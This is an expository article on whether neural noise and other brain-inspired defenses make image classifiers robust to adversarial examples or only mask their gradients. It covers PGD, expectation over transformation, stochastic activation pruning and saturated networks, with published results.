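# Neural noise as a defense against adversarial examples: real robustness or hidden gradients

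## Neuronal noise, adversarial attacks and hidden gradients

Neural noise is random variation that researchers add to the activations of an artificial neural network, so that the same input produces slightly different internal signals each time. The idea comes from the visual cortex, where neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image. Some noisy networks keep more of their accuracy than ordinary ones when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs, but researchers disagree about why. The noise may make a network harder to fool, or it may only disrupt the calculation that attackers use to find inputs that fool it. In the second case, those inputs still exist, and attackers can find them with a better calculation.

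### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to many tiny changes adding up. One unit of a network might compute a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of typical size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε·m·n. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so an attack with ε at 8/255 moves the sum by about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by less than 2m if all the weights are equally large, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

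The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, here to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets a pixel's brightness change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The budget is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may alter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and, if the network is noisy, the distribution of its noise, but not the noise draw, the particular random sample the network uses for one forward pass. Carlini and colleagues accept that the draw may be kept secret as long as the defender makes a fresh one every time.

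Researchers report a defended network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. An attack can't try every permitted change to an image, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. A high figure may mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack was bad at finding them.

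The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which each pixel would raise it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. On handwritten digits, a single step of this kind with a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

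Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. The argument presupposes that the gradient points somewhere useful.

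The same paper put adversarial training, the practice of training a network on adversarial examples made against it, into its now standard form. The training procedure looks for the weights that minimize the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD supplies an approximate worst-case change δ at each training step. Adversarial training with PGD has held up well, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) showed this by comparing 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% clean accuracy. On average, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at that budget had clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of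 the same or a similar design. Noise-based defenses should be compared with these figures.

Bunzel's robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers often tuned PGD badly. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without randomness, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In 13 cases the difference was more than ten points. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from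 47% to 44%.

AutoAttack also has a version for randomized models. At each step it averages 20 gradients taken at the same point, and it reports the mean robust accuracy over five runs. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomized defenses, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. For one defense, it was 26.3% instead of the published 52.8%.

### Variability in the cortex and its artificial copy

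A neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process vision, fires a different number of electrical spikes each time an animal sees the same picture. The variance of this count across trials is roughly proportional to its mean and often close to it. In a Poisson process, where events occur independently at a given rate, the variance equals the mean. A Poisson neuron that averages 9 spikes therefore has a standard deviation of 3, and one that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10.

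The variability may come from the neuron's firing threshold. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, recorded the voltage inside V1 neurons and found that it varied little from trial to trial. In one cell, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold across the stimuli, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold. Many stimuli bring the average voltage barely up to the threshold, so a small fluctuation can determine whether a trial produces hardly any spikes or many. Carandini added that nobody knew what computational advantage this amplification might bring, and resistance to adversarial examples is one possibility proposed since.

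Poisson statistics only approximate the variability of neuronal spiking. A Poisson process has a variance-to-mean ratio of one, but *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* reports that in macaque V1 the ratio falls as a stimulus grows to fill the area a neuron responds to and the firing rate rises. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* reports that the irregularity of spiking also differs between neurons, cortical areas and cognitive states. *Identification of interacting neural populations* explains that neuroscientists use "noise" for variation they do not understand or can ignore for some limited purpose, and that what they call noise today may later be recognized as signal.

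The simplest artificial copy keeps only the link between variance and mean. It takes an activation z, the number that a unit passes on to the next layer, and adds Gaussian noise of variance |z|:

z̃ = z + √|z| · ξ, where ξ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

This noise is Poisson-like. Larger activations receive more noise in absolute terms but less relative to their size. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 for an activation of 4, which is half the activation, and 10 for an activation of 100, which is a tenth. The best-known network with this kind of noise is VOneNet, an image classifier whose first stage is a fixed, noisy model of the primary visual cortex (V1).

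### Obfuscated gradients

FGSM and PGD both depend on the gradient, so a defense that damages the gradient can defeat them without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They distinguished three kinds of damage to the gradient.

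Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. One of the nine defenses encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of zeros and ones, a step that is not differentiable. An earlier attack designed for that encoding had left 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

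Gradients can shrink to almost nothing (vanish) or grow without limit (explode) as they pass back through a very long computation. They can also vanish at the output. Croce and Hein showed that when a network is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack using that loss but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

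Stochastic gradients are the kind that matters most for neural noise. If the network is random, so is its gradient, and an attacker who computes it from a single noise draw gets a direction that may suit that draw and no other. The formula for Poisson-like noise makes this concrete. An attacker who differentiates through it multiplies the gradient at each unit by

dz̃/dz = 1 + ξ · sign(z) / (2√|z|)

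For an activation of 100, this factor stays between 0.9 and 1.1 on about 95% of draws and barely distorts the attacker's gradient. For an activation of 0.01, it has a standard deviation of 5 and is negative on about 42% of draws, which gives the attacker a gradient with the wrong sign. The factor averages about 1 over many draws, so attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step.

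Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a network may have bad gradients. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attacker who cannot see inside the network may beat one who can. Random search within the budget may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger budget may fail to bring more successful attacks, or an unlimited one may fail to bring accuracy to zero. They warned that these signs may not catch every case, so a network that shows none of them may still have bad gradients.

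### Three ways noise could raise robust accuracy

Training with noise could change what the network learns. A network that must give the right answer despite random disturbances may settle on weights that make it less sensitive to small changes of any kind. This robustness would be real and stored in the weights, so it should remain when the experimenter switches off the noise and attacks the network again. An older experiment gives reason to doubt that this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise on every pixel, and FGSM examples still fooled them 86.2% or 90.4% of the time, depending on the noise, compared with 89.4% without it. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Zero-mean noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so it gives the network little practice against attacks. However, that experiment added noise to the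 pixels, and noise inside a network may act differently.

Noise could also mask small perturbations at test time. Suppose a single unit gives the right answer whenever its input is above zero, a clean image puts the input at 1, and an attacker can lower it by 1.2. Without noise, the unit is right on the clean image and wrong on the attacked one. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, it is right on 69% of draws for the clean image and 46% for the attacked image. This too is real robustness, because the attacker's change is now small relative to the random variation, and knowing the gradient doesn't change that. But it greatly reduces accuracy on the clean image. Full-size networks show the same trade-off. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) reports that accuracy falls as the noise grows, whatever its distribution, so the designer has to find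 a level that protects the network without lowering accuracy too much.

Finally, noise could raise robust accuracy merely by making the attacker's gradient unreliable, leaving as many adversarial examples as before. This gain would be an artifact of the attack. It should shrink when the attacker averages the gradient over more draws of the noise, or builds adversarial examples on a noise-free copy of the network and tries them on the noisy one. A careful evaluation therefore increases the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling, and adds a gradient-free attack as a check.

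In a harsher test, the experimenter freezes the noise by picking one random draw, showing it to the attacker, and using the same draw to score the result. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, did this with a diffusion model that adds noise to an image and then removes it before classification, a defense that isn't based on the brain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.9% against plain PGD, 59.3% against PGD with EOT and 23.7% with the noise frozen. Clean accuracy stayed near 86%. Liu and Wei count the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

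The 12.6 points that disappeared under EOT were certainly an artifact, because an attacker without any secret knowledge removed them. The other 35.6 points are harder to attribute. Freezing the noise repairs the gradient, but it also removes the blur and reveals the noise draw, which a white-box attacker is not supposed to know. On average, a perturbation tailored to a known draw can always do at least as much damage as one that must work for all draws. With perfect attacks, then, the frozen figure is a lower bound on accuracy under fresh noise, and the true value for this defense probably lies between 23.7% and 59.3%. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.17 between the two perturbations, which is evidence that the EOT attack was far from ideal for each draw. But that does not show that a better single perturbation exists that would work across most draws.

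The figure with frozen noise depends on the attack and on how much of the noise is frozen. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested a similar diffusion defense and still measured 67% with frozen noise, compared with 88% with fresh noise. They froze only the noise added at the start, while Liu and Wei also froze the noise in the later denoising steps, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection came from the denoising and little from the randomness. A result as high as theirs with frozen noise is good evidence of real robustness only if the attack on the frozen network was strong.

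### One draw or a majority vote

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a noisy network may label the same altered image correctly on one draw of the noise and incorrectly on the next. Unlike an ordinary network, it therefore has no fixed set of adversarial examples to count, so the evaluator has to choose a scoring rule.

Single-draw scoring runs the network once per image and, in effect, averages the chance p of a correct label over the test set. A majority vote runs it many times on each image and takes the most frequent label. Athalye and colleagues, to be strict with their own attacks, sometimes counted a success only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Lucas and colleagues considered the opposite case, an attacker who submits the same image N times and needs only one error. The network then survives with probability pᴺ.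 The rules give very different figures for the same network, as a calculation for a problem with two classes shows:

| Chance of a correct label on one draw | Score with one draw | Score with a majority vote of 101 draws | Right at least once in 10 tries | Right on all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 2% | 99.4% | under 0.1% |
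| 0.1 | 10% | under 0.1% | 65% | under 0.1% |

Voting over many noisy draws makes the network's output for each image more predictable. This helps the defender when the correct label is the most likely one and helps the attacker otherwise, so voting can raise or lower robust accuracy. It also removes most of the attacker's uncertainty about the noise, because the result of a large vote hardly changes when the vote is repeated. For the same reason, EOT suits a voting network better than one that uses a single draw. Liu and Wei note that an averaged gradient approximates the gradient of the averaged network, but evaluators usually test the resulting image on a single draw, which is a different target.

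In the one-unit example, a majority vote over enough noisy draws gives the same results as the unit without noise. The vote classifies the clean image correctly, because 69% of its draws are correct, and misclassifies the attacked image, because only 46% are. Deeper networks can behave differently because their noise passes through further nonlinear layers before the vote, and the averaged network can respond more smoothly to small changes than the noise-free one.

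## Randomly silenced neurons: how an attack averages over noise

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) defends a network by silencing a random selection of its units each time it classifies an image. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took the idea from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows their strategy often does best to choose moves at random. Anyone can add SAP to a trained network without retraining it. Researchers have attacked it with two different methods, the first of which turned out to work only against a weakened copy.

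### How SAP works and what its designers found

In each layer, SAP picks units at random, and larger activations have a higher chance of being picked. If the layer has activations h₁ to hₙ, a single pick selects unit j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)

SAP makes r picks, normally as many as the layer has units, and the same unit can come up more than once. It then sets every unit that never came up to zero. Unit j survives with probability

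qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

SAP divides each surviving unit's output by its survival probability q, which keeps the unit's average output at hⱼ. In a large layer, a unit of average size survives about 63% of the time, and a unit three times that size survives about 95% of the time. A unit a tenth of the average size survives about 10% of the time, and when it does, SAP multiplies its output by about ten. For weak units, the variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the activation, much like Poisson noise. For very strong units, the noise almost disappears.

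Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. They attacked it with a version of PGD that moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and averaged the gradient over 10 noise draws. They also tried adversarial examples made on the network without SAP.

| Perturbation budget | Plain network | SAP, attacked with its own averaged gradients | SAP, attacked with the plain network's gradients |
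|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

SAP lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points and seemed to raise robust accuracy by 45.7 points at a budget of 4/255. But the last column casts doubt on that gain, because an attacker who ignored SAP did far better than one who took it into account, even though an attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore it. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to attacks on SAP being noisier and needing more computation. Their attack was also very short, with only four steps at the largest of these budgets.

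The same researchers added Gaussian noise to the activations of the plain network and found no gain in robustness. They could not explain why SAP did better.

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP in the same year, also with 10 noise draws per step. In their experiments they generally ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, until the attack converged. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, because SAP divides by survival probabilities that can be close to zero. They measured 9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, and 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, robust accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, later showed that these figures came from a faulty implementation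 of SAP. The averaging method, EOT, is now a routine part of testing noisy networks.

### Why averaging gradients works

EOT was first used on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to fool an image classifier from any viewpoint and in any light, so they treated each combination of viewpoint and lighting as a random transformation of the object. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to fool the classifier, which labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. An attacker faces the same problem with a noisy network, except that random draws of noise replace the changes in viewpoint and lighting.

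Let L(x, ξ) be the loss on image x when the noise draw is ξ. The attacker can't know the draw in advance and therefore tries to raise the average loss over all draws:

J(x) = E[L(x, ξ)] = ∫ L(x, ξ) ρ(ξ) dξ

Here ρ(ξ) is the probability density of the noise. It does not depend on the image, so the gradient with respect to x can move inside the integral:

∇J(x) = ∫ ∇L(x, ξ) ρ(ξ) dξ = E[∇L(x, ξ)]

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. The attacker estimates it from m independent draws:

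ĝ = (1/m) · [∇L(x, ξ₁) + … + ∇L(x, ξₘ)]

This estimate is correct on average. If one component of the gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, the same component of the estimate has standard deviation σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

The derivation requires that the distribution of the noise not depend on the image and that, for a fixed draw, the loss change continuously with the image. Poisson-like noise satisfies both conditions, at least away from activations of exactly zero, because ξ always comes from the same normal distribution and the activation only scales it. SAP fails both because a small change to the image alters each unit's chance of surviving, and the output jumps when a unit drops out.

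### The algorithm and its cost

PGD with EOT takes a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of draws m:

1. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Draw m fresh samples of the noise.
3. For each sample, run the network on the current image, compute the loss and trace its gradient back to the pixels.
4. Average the m gradients to get ĝ.
5. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of its component of ĝ.
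6. Pull any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range back to the edge.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 until T steps are complete.
8. Classify the final image with new noise that played no part in the attack.

With m = 1, this is plain PGD on a noisy network. The attack computes T × m gradients per image, so 40 steps with 10 draws per step take 400 gradients. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes an attack with 20 steps and 1,000 draws per step, which takes 20,000.

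For SAP, Dhillon and colleagues needed about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors to compute one gradient for each of 512 images. At that rate, a single attack step with 1,000 draws would take about six hours. Athalye and colleagues argue that this kind of added computing time should not count as robustness. A defense that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if it is fooled by the same perturbations.

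### How many draws an attacker needs

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the averaged gradient doesn't have to be exact. Suppose one component has a true mean of 0.2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the average of m draws has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 58% for one draw, 74% for 10 and 98% for 100.

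A single draw is hardly better than a coin toss, but PGD takes many steps, each with new noise, so plain iteration also averages over the noise. If a pixel has a 58% chance of moving the right way at each step, it moves that way by an average of 0.16 step sizes per step, or about 8 step sizes after 50 steps. The standard deviation of this total is about 7 step sizes, so roughly one pixel in ten would still end up having moved the wrong way.

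The perturbation budget makes this slow averaging less effective. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel reaches the edge after four net steps. Further steps in the right direction then achieve nothing, while each wrong step still pulls the pixel back. The last column of this table gives the pixel's average position over a long attack, if the mean gradient stays the same throughout:

| Draws per step | Gradients in 50 steps | Chance of the right sign | Net steps the right way in 50, ignoring the budget | Average position, as a share of the budget |
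|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58% | 8 | 47% |
| 10 | 500 | 74% | 24 | 86% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 98% | 48 | 99% |

An attacker can also take smaller steps. With one draw per step and steps of 0.5/255, the pixel settles at about 83% of the budget after around a hundred steps. Long attacks with small steps can thus average out much of the noise, as EOT does. A one-step attack can't correct its errors in later steps. If all pixels mattered equally and had gradients as noisy as this one, FGSM with a single draw would achieve only 16% of its full effect on a linear unit, compared with 95% for 100 draws.

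This makes the original test of SAP look weak, even though it used averaged gradients. At a budget of 4/255, the attack took four steps and computed 40 gradients per image in total. Plain PGD with several hundred small steps might have been a stronger attack on a network with similarly noisy gradients.

### Averaging the losses or averaging the output

The derivation above averages the losses, but a defender may average the network's outputs before choosing a label, as SAP does. The attacker should then raise the loss of the averaged output. If P(x, ξ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label on one draw, the two objectives are

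average of the losses: E[−log P(x, ξ)]

loss of the averaged output: −log E[P(x, ξ)]

Suppose there are only two equally likely draws, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.01 on the other. The average of the losses is 2.36, while the loss of the averaged output is 0.79. In a problem with two classes, the draw that the network already gets wrong has about ten times as much influence as the other on the gradient of the average loss, so the attack mostly works on the draw where it has already succeeded. With the loss of the averaged output, the draw that the network still gets right has about nine times as much influence on the gradient as the other.

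Some classifiers take a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue that, when attacking such a classifier, the difference between the average loss over the copies and the loss of their averaged output is crucial. An attack on the average loss looks for an image that fools the underlying network despite the noise. An attack on the loss of the averaged output directly lowers the combined probability of the correct label, and this approach gave them their strongest attacks.

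Its gradient is harder to estimate, because the logarithm of an average over a few draws is biased. The bias disappears as m grows, and Salman and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 128 draws. But the choice doesn't always matter. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) attacked a classifier that picks one of two networks at random, and found little or no difference between averaging the losses and averaging the networks' raw output scores.

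### How averaging failed against SAP

Carlini wrote the copy of SAP used in the 2018 attack and later took sole responsibility for the error in it. The copy classified each image with a single pass through the network, whereas SAP's designers averaged the outputs of several passes. A single pass is less accurate, and the copy kept clean accuracy near 83% by making twice as many picks per layer as it should have. It therefore dropped fewer units, and a unit of average size survived about 86% of the time instead of 63%.

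When Dhillon and Carlini corrected the copy and averaged 100 passes per image, the 2018 attack no longer worked, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. They measured this accuracy with a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label. At a budget of 0.031, it succeeded less than half the time even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made on the plain network did better, succeeding 70% of the time, which was again a sign of bad gradients.

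The new attack ran SAP as usual in the forward pass but computed the gradient as if no unit had been dropped. It reduced SAP's robust accuracy to 0.1%. Athalye and colleagues had used the same kind of substitution against non-differentiable defenses. The 2018 conclusion that SAP offers almost no protection at this budget was therefore right, although averaging alone had not established it.

Dhillon and Carlini attribute the failure partly to gradient masking and say that SAP's randomness makes the attacker's optimization difficult. The formula for SAP suggests a more specific problem. A unit with positive activation h has an average output of h, so the slope of its average output is 1. Suppose the attack code differentiates straight through SAP's division by q, as the exploding gradients in the 2018 attack suggest. It then treats the choice of survivors as fixed, and the slope it finds, averaged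 over all draws, is

1 − h · q′/q

where q′ is the rate at which the unit's chance of survival grows with h. In a large layer, this comes to about 0.84 for a unit three times the average size, 0.42 for a unit of average size and 0.05 for one a tenth of the average size. More draws cannot correct the error, because every draw ignores how the image affects which units survive. In the faulty copy, the slope for an average unit would have been 0.69, so its gradients were less distorted. Leaving the dropping out of the gradient, as in the successful attack, gives every unit the correct slope of 1. This may not be the whole explanation, since a deep network contains many such layers, but it does show that an averaged gradient can be wrong however many draws go into it.

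### Noise in the pixels and noise in every layer

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed how much a result can depend on whether the attack fully accounts for the noise. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they added uniform random noise to the pixels before classification. When the defender voted over many noise draws and the attacker optimized over the same number, accuracy fell to 0%. With a single noise draw, the attack was not fully optimized against the defense, and accuracy was about 40% or higher.

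The experiment used only 100 images. Its attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, with no fixed limit per pixel, so the 0% is not comparable with results at 8/255. The defender's number of draws also changed along with the attacker's. EOT works better against a vote than against a single draw, so better optimization may account for only part of the 40-point difference.

Dziedzic and Krishnan got a different result for RobustNet, which adds random noise before every convolutional layer. Unlike SAP, RobustNet is trained with its noise on. It had 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding EOT with 10 draws to a 40-step PGD attack lowered its robust accuracy by only about 10 points more than plain PGD did, and further draws helped the attack less and less.

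They concluded that RobustNet hides its gradients by randomizing them and that EOT only partly recovers useful gradients. But returns would also diminish if 10 draws over 40 steps had already removed most of the sampling error and the remaining accuracy were real. Dziedzic and Krishnan themselves found that defenses of this kind offer almost no robustness to attackers who know about them unless the network was trained with the noise. This is consistent with SAP falling to 0.1% and RobustNet not collapsing under EOT.

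A gradient-free attack could have helped decide between these explanations, but noise disrupts such attacks too. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried one that starts from a misclassified image and moves it step by step toward the original while checking that the label stays wrong. At first, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began, because the noise had changed. They reran the starting procedure until every image in a batch was misclassified, but the attack still failed. Testing each move several times would have helped, but it would have taken several times as much computation.

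### What correct gradients do not guarantee

Even an exact expected gradient gives the slope of the average loss at only one point. If the average loss is uneven, following the gradient may leave the attacker stuck at a small peak. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* by averaging gradients over random points near the current image. With k nearby points and m noise draws at each, one step requires k × m gradients.

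In 100-step attacks on CIFAR-10, this smoothing reduced robust accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% for one defense with correlated Gaussian noise, and from 31.4% to 13.7% for a network with independent noise in its layers. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested smoothing on a noiseless network whose units respond in sudden jumps, and robust accuracy fell from 48.2% to 30.7%. Because that network had no noise to average, smoothing must help in some way that EOT does not.

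An attacker who averages also assumes that the change with the highest expected loss causes the most errors, which can be false. For example, a classifier might pick one of two linear networks with equal probability, and the attacker might be able to move the image a total distance of 1. Moving it 0.8 in one direction fools the first network, and moving it 0.8 at right angles to that fools the second. If the attacker moves the image the full distance in either direction, the classifier is wrong half the time and the expected loss is 0.58. But the expected loss is highest, at 0.65, when the attacker moves the image the full distance halfway between the two directions. That change moves the image only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither network.

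Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same effect in real networks. Their classifier picked at random between an adversarially trained network and a second network trained to resist the first one's adversarial examples. With only two networks, the attacker can compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD with this exact gradient left 61.1% robust accuracy. An attack that worked through the networks one at a time, and judged each change by the errors it caused rather than by the loss, left 40.7%. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7% under ordinary PGD, so the randomness that seemed to help had reduced robustness.

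PGD did no better when the attacker used ten random restarts and kept the result with the highest expected loss, which left accuracy at 62.95%. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller when the classifier chose among independently trained networks that were all about equally robust. Different noise draws in a single network probably resemble one another more closely than Dbouk and Shanbhag's two networks did. The gap is therefore likely to be smaller for neural noise too, although the derivation of EOT does not rule one out.

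## Saturated networks and multi-resolution ensembles: two brain-inspired defenses with misleading gradients

Gradients can mislead an attacker even when a network contains no noise. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks whose units were almost always fully on or fully off, and standard gradient attacks failed against them. In 2024, a defense modeled partly on eye movements combined random changes to the image with an unusual way of merging predictions, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to the best published figure. Other researchers later adapted their attacks to each defense and fooled the networks on most images.

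### Units that are fully on or fully off

A neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, branching fibers that carry small voltage changes toward the cell body. Nayebi and Ganguli point out that a dendrite can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs before its own electrical activity makes it respond more like a switch. Adversarial examples depend on the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes, so switch-like units might block them.

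Nayebi and Ganguli did not copy dendrites directly. They pushed ordinary artificial units into saturation, the range in which a unit's output hardly changes with its input z. One of their networks used sigmoid units, whose output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · Σ φ(z), summed over all units in all layers

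For sigmoid units, φ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0 and approaches zero where the sigmoid is flat. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, φ(z) is max(0, z). During training, they gradually raised the weight λ from zero.

They tested the networks on handwritten digits with FGSM, at a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

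| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.4% | 99.4% / 5.6% |
| With FGSM examples | 92.3% / 81.7% | 92.3% / 91.0% | 99.3% / 83.8% |
| With the saturation penalty | 97.0% / 94.4% | 95.2% / 94.6% | 99.3% / 98.5% |

The saturated networks did better than adversarially trained ones without ever training on an adversarial example, and they lost little or no clean accuracy.

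Longer attacks also failed. Nayebi and Ganguli tried to turn images of one digit into another with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size. They usually fooled an ordinary network in fewer than 10 steps, but in several cases they could not fool a saturated one in 30 million. L-BFGS, an optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed for most pairs of digits after 1,000 steps.

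### Why the attacks failed

For a sigmoid unit, the penalty equals the slope of the unit's response. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, so training minimized a factor in the attacker's gradient. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20. The slopes from two layers of units at z = 20 multiply the gradient by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

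A small slope does not mean that the nearest adversarial example is far away. Suppose a network's confidence in the wrong label depends on the brightness x of a single pixel:

confidence in the wrong label = σ(k(x − 0.6))

The clean image has x = 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can always raise the pixel past 0.6 and change the label. With k = 10, the slope at the clean image is about 2, and FGSM correctly raises the pixel. With k = 2,000, the slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel at 0.5, even though raising it past 0.6 would still change the label.

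In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) found this problem in their own trained copies of the saturated networks. In the saturated version of a sigmoid network, 98.2% of the gradient components were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every component was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

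They repaired the gradient by computing it with a lower sigmoid gain, the factor that multiplies each unit's input. This is like replacing k = 2,000 with k = 10 in the example above. When they tested the resulting images on the original network at full gain, robust accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the final layer that turns scores into probabilities had saturated, so they scaled down its inputs instead. Robust accuracy there fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

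Brendel and Bethge call the necessary reduction in gain modest, because deeply saturated units stay close to 0 or 1 when their inputs shrink somewhat. But their attack worked well only at gains below a thousandth of the original, which suggests that the penalty had pushed the units far into saturation. Without the original code, they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type with the highest robust accuracy in the original paper. Still, their copies reproduced the high accuracy under plain FGSM, and one change to the gradient calculation removed nearly all of that accuracy.

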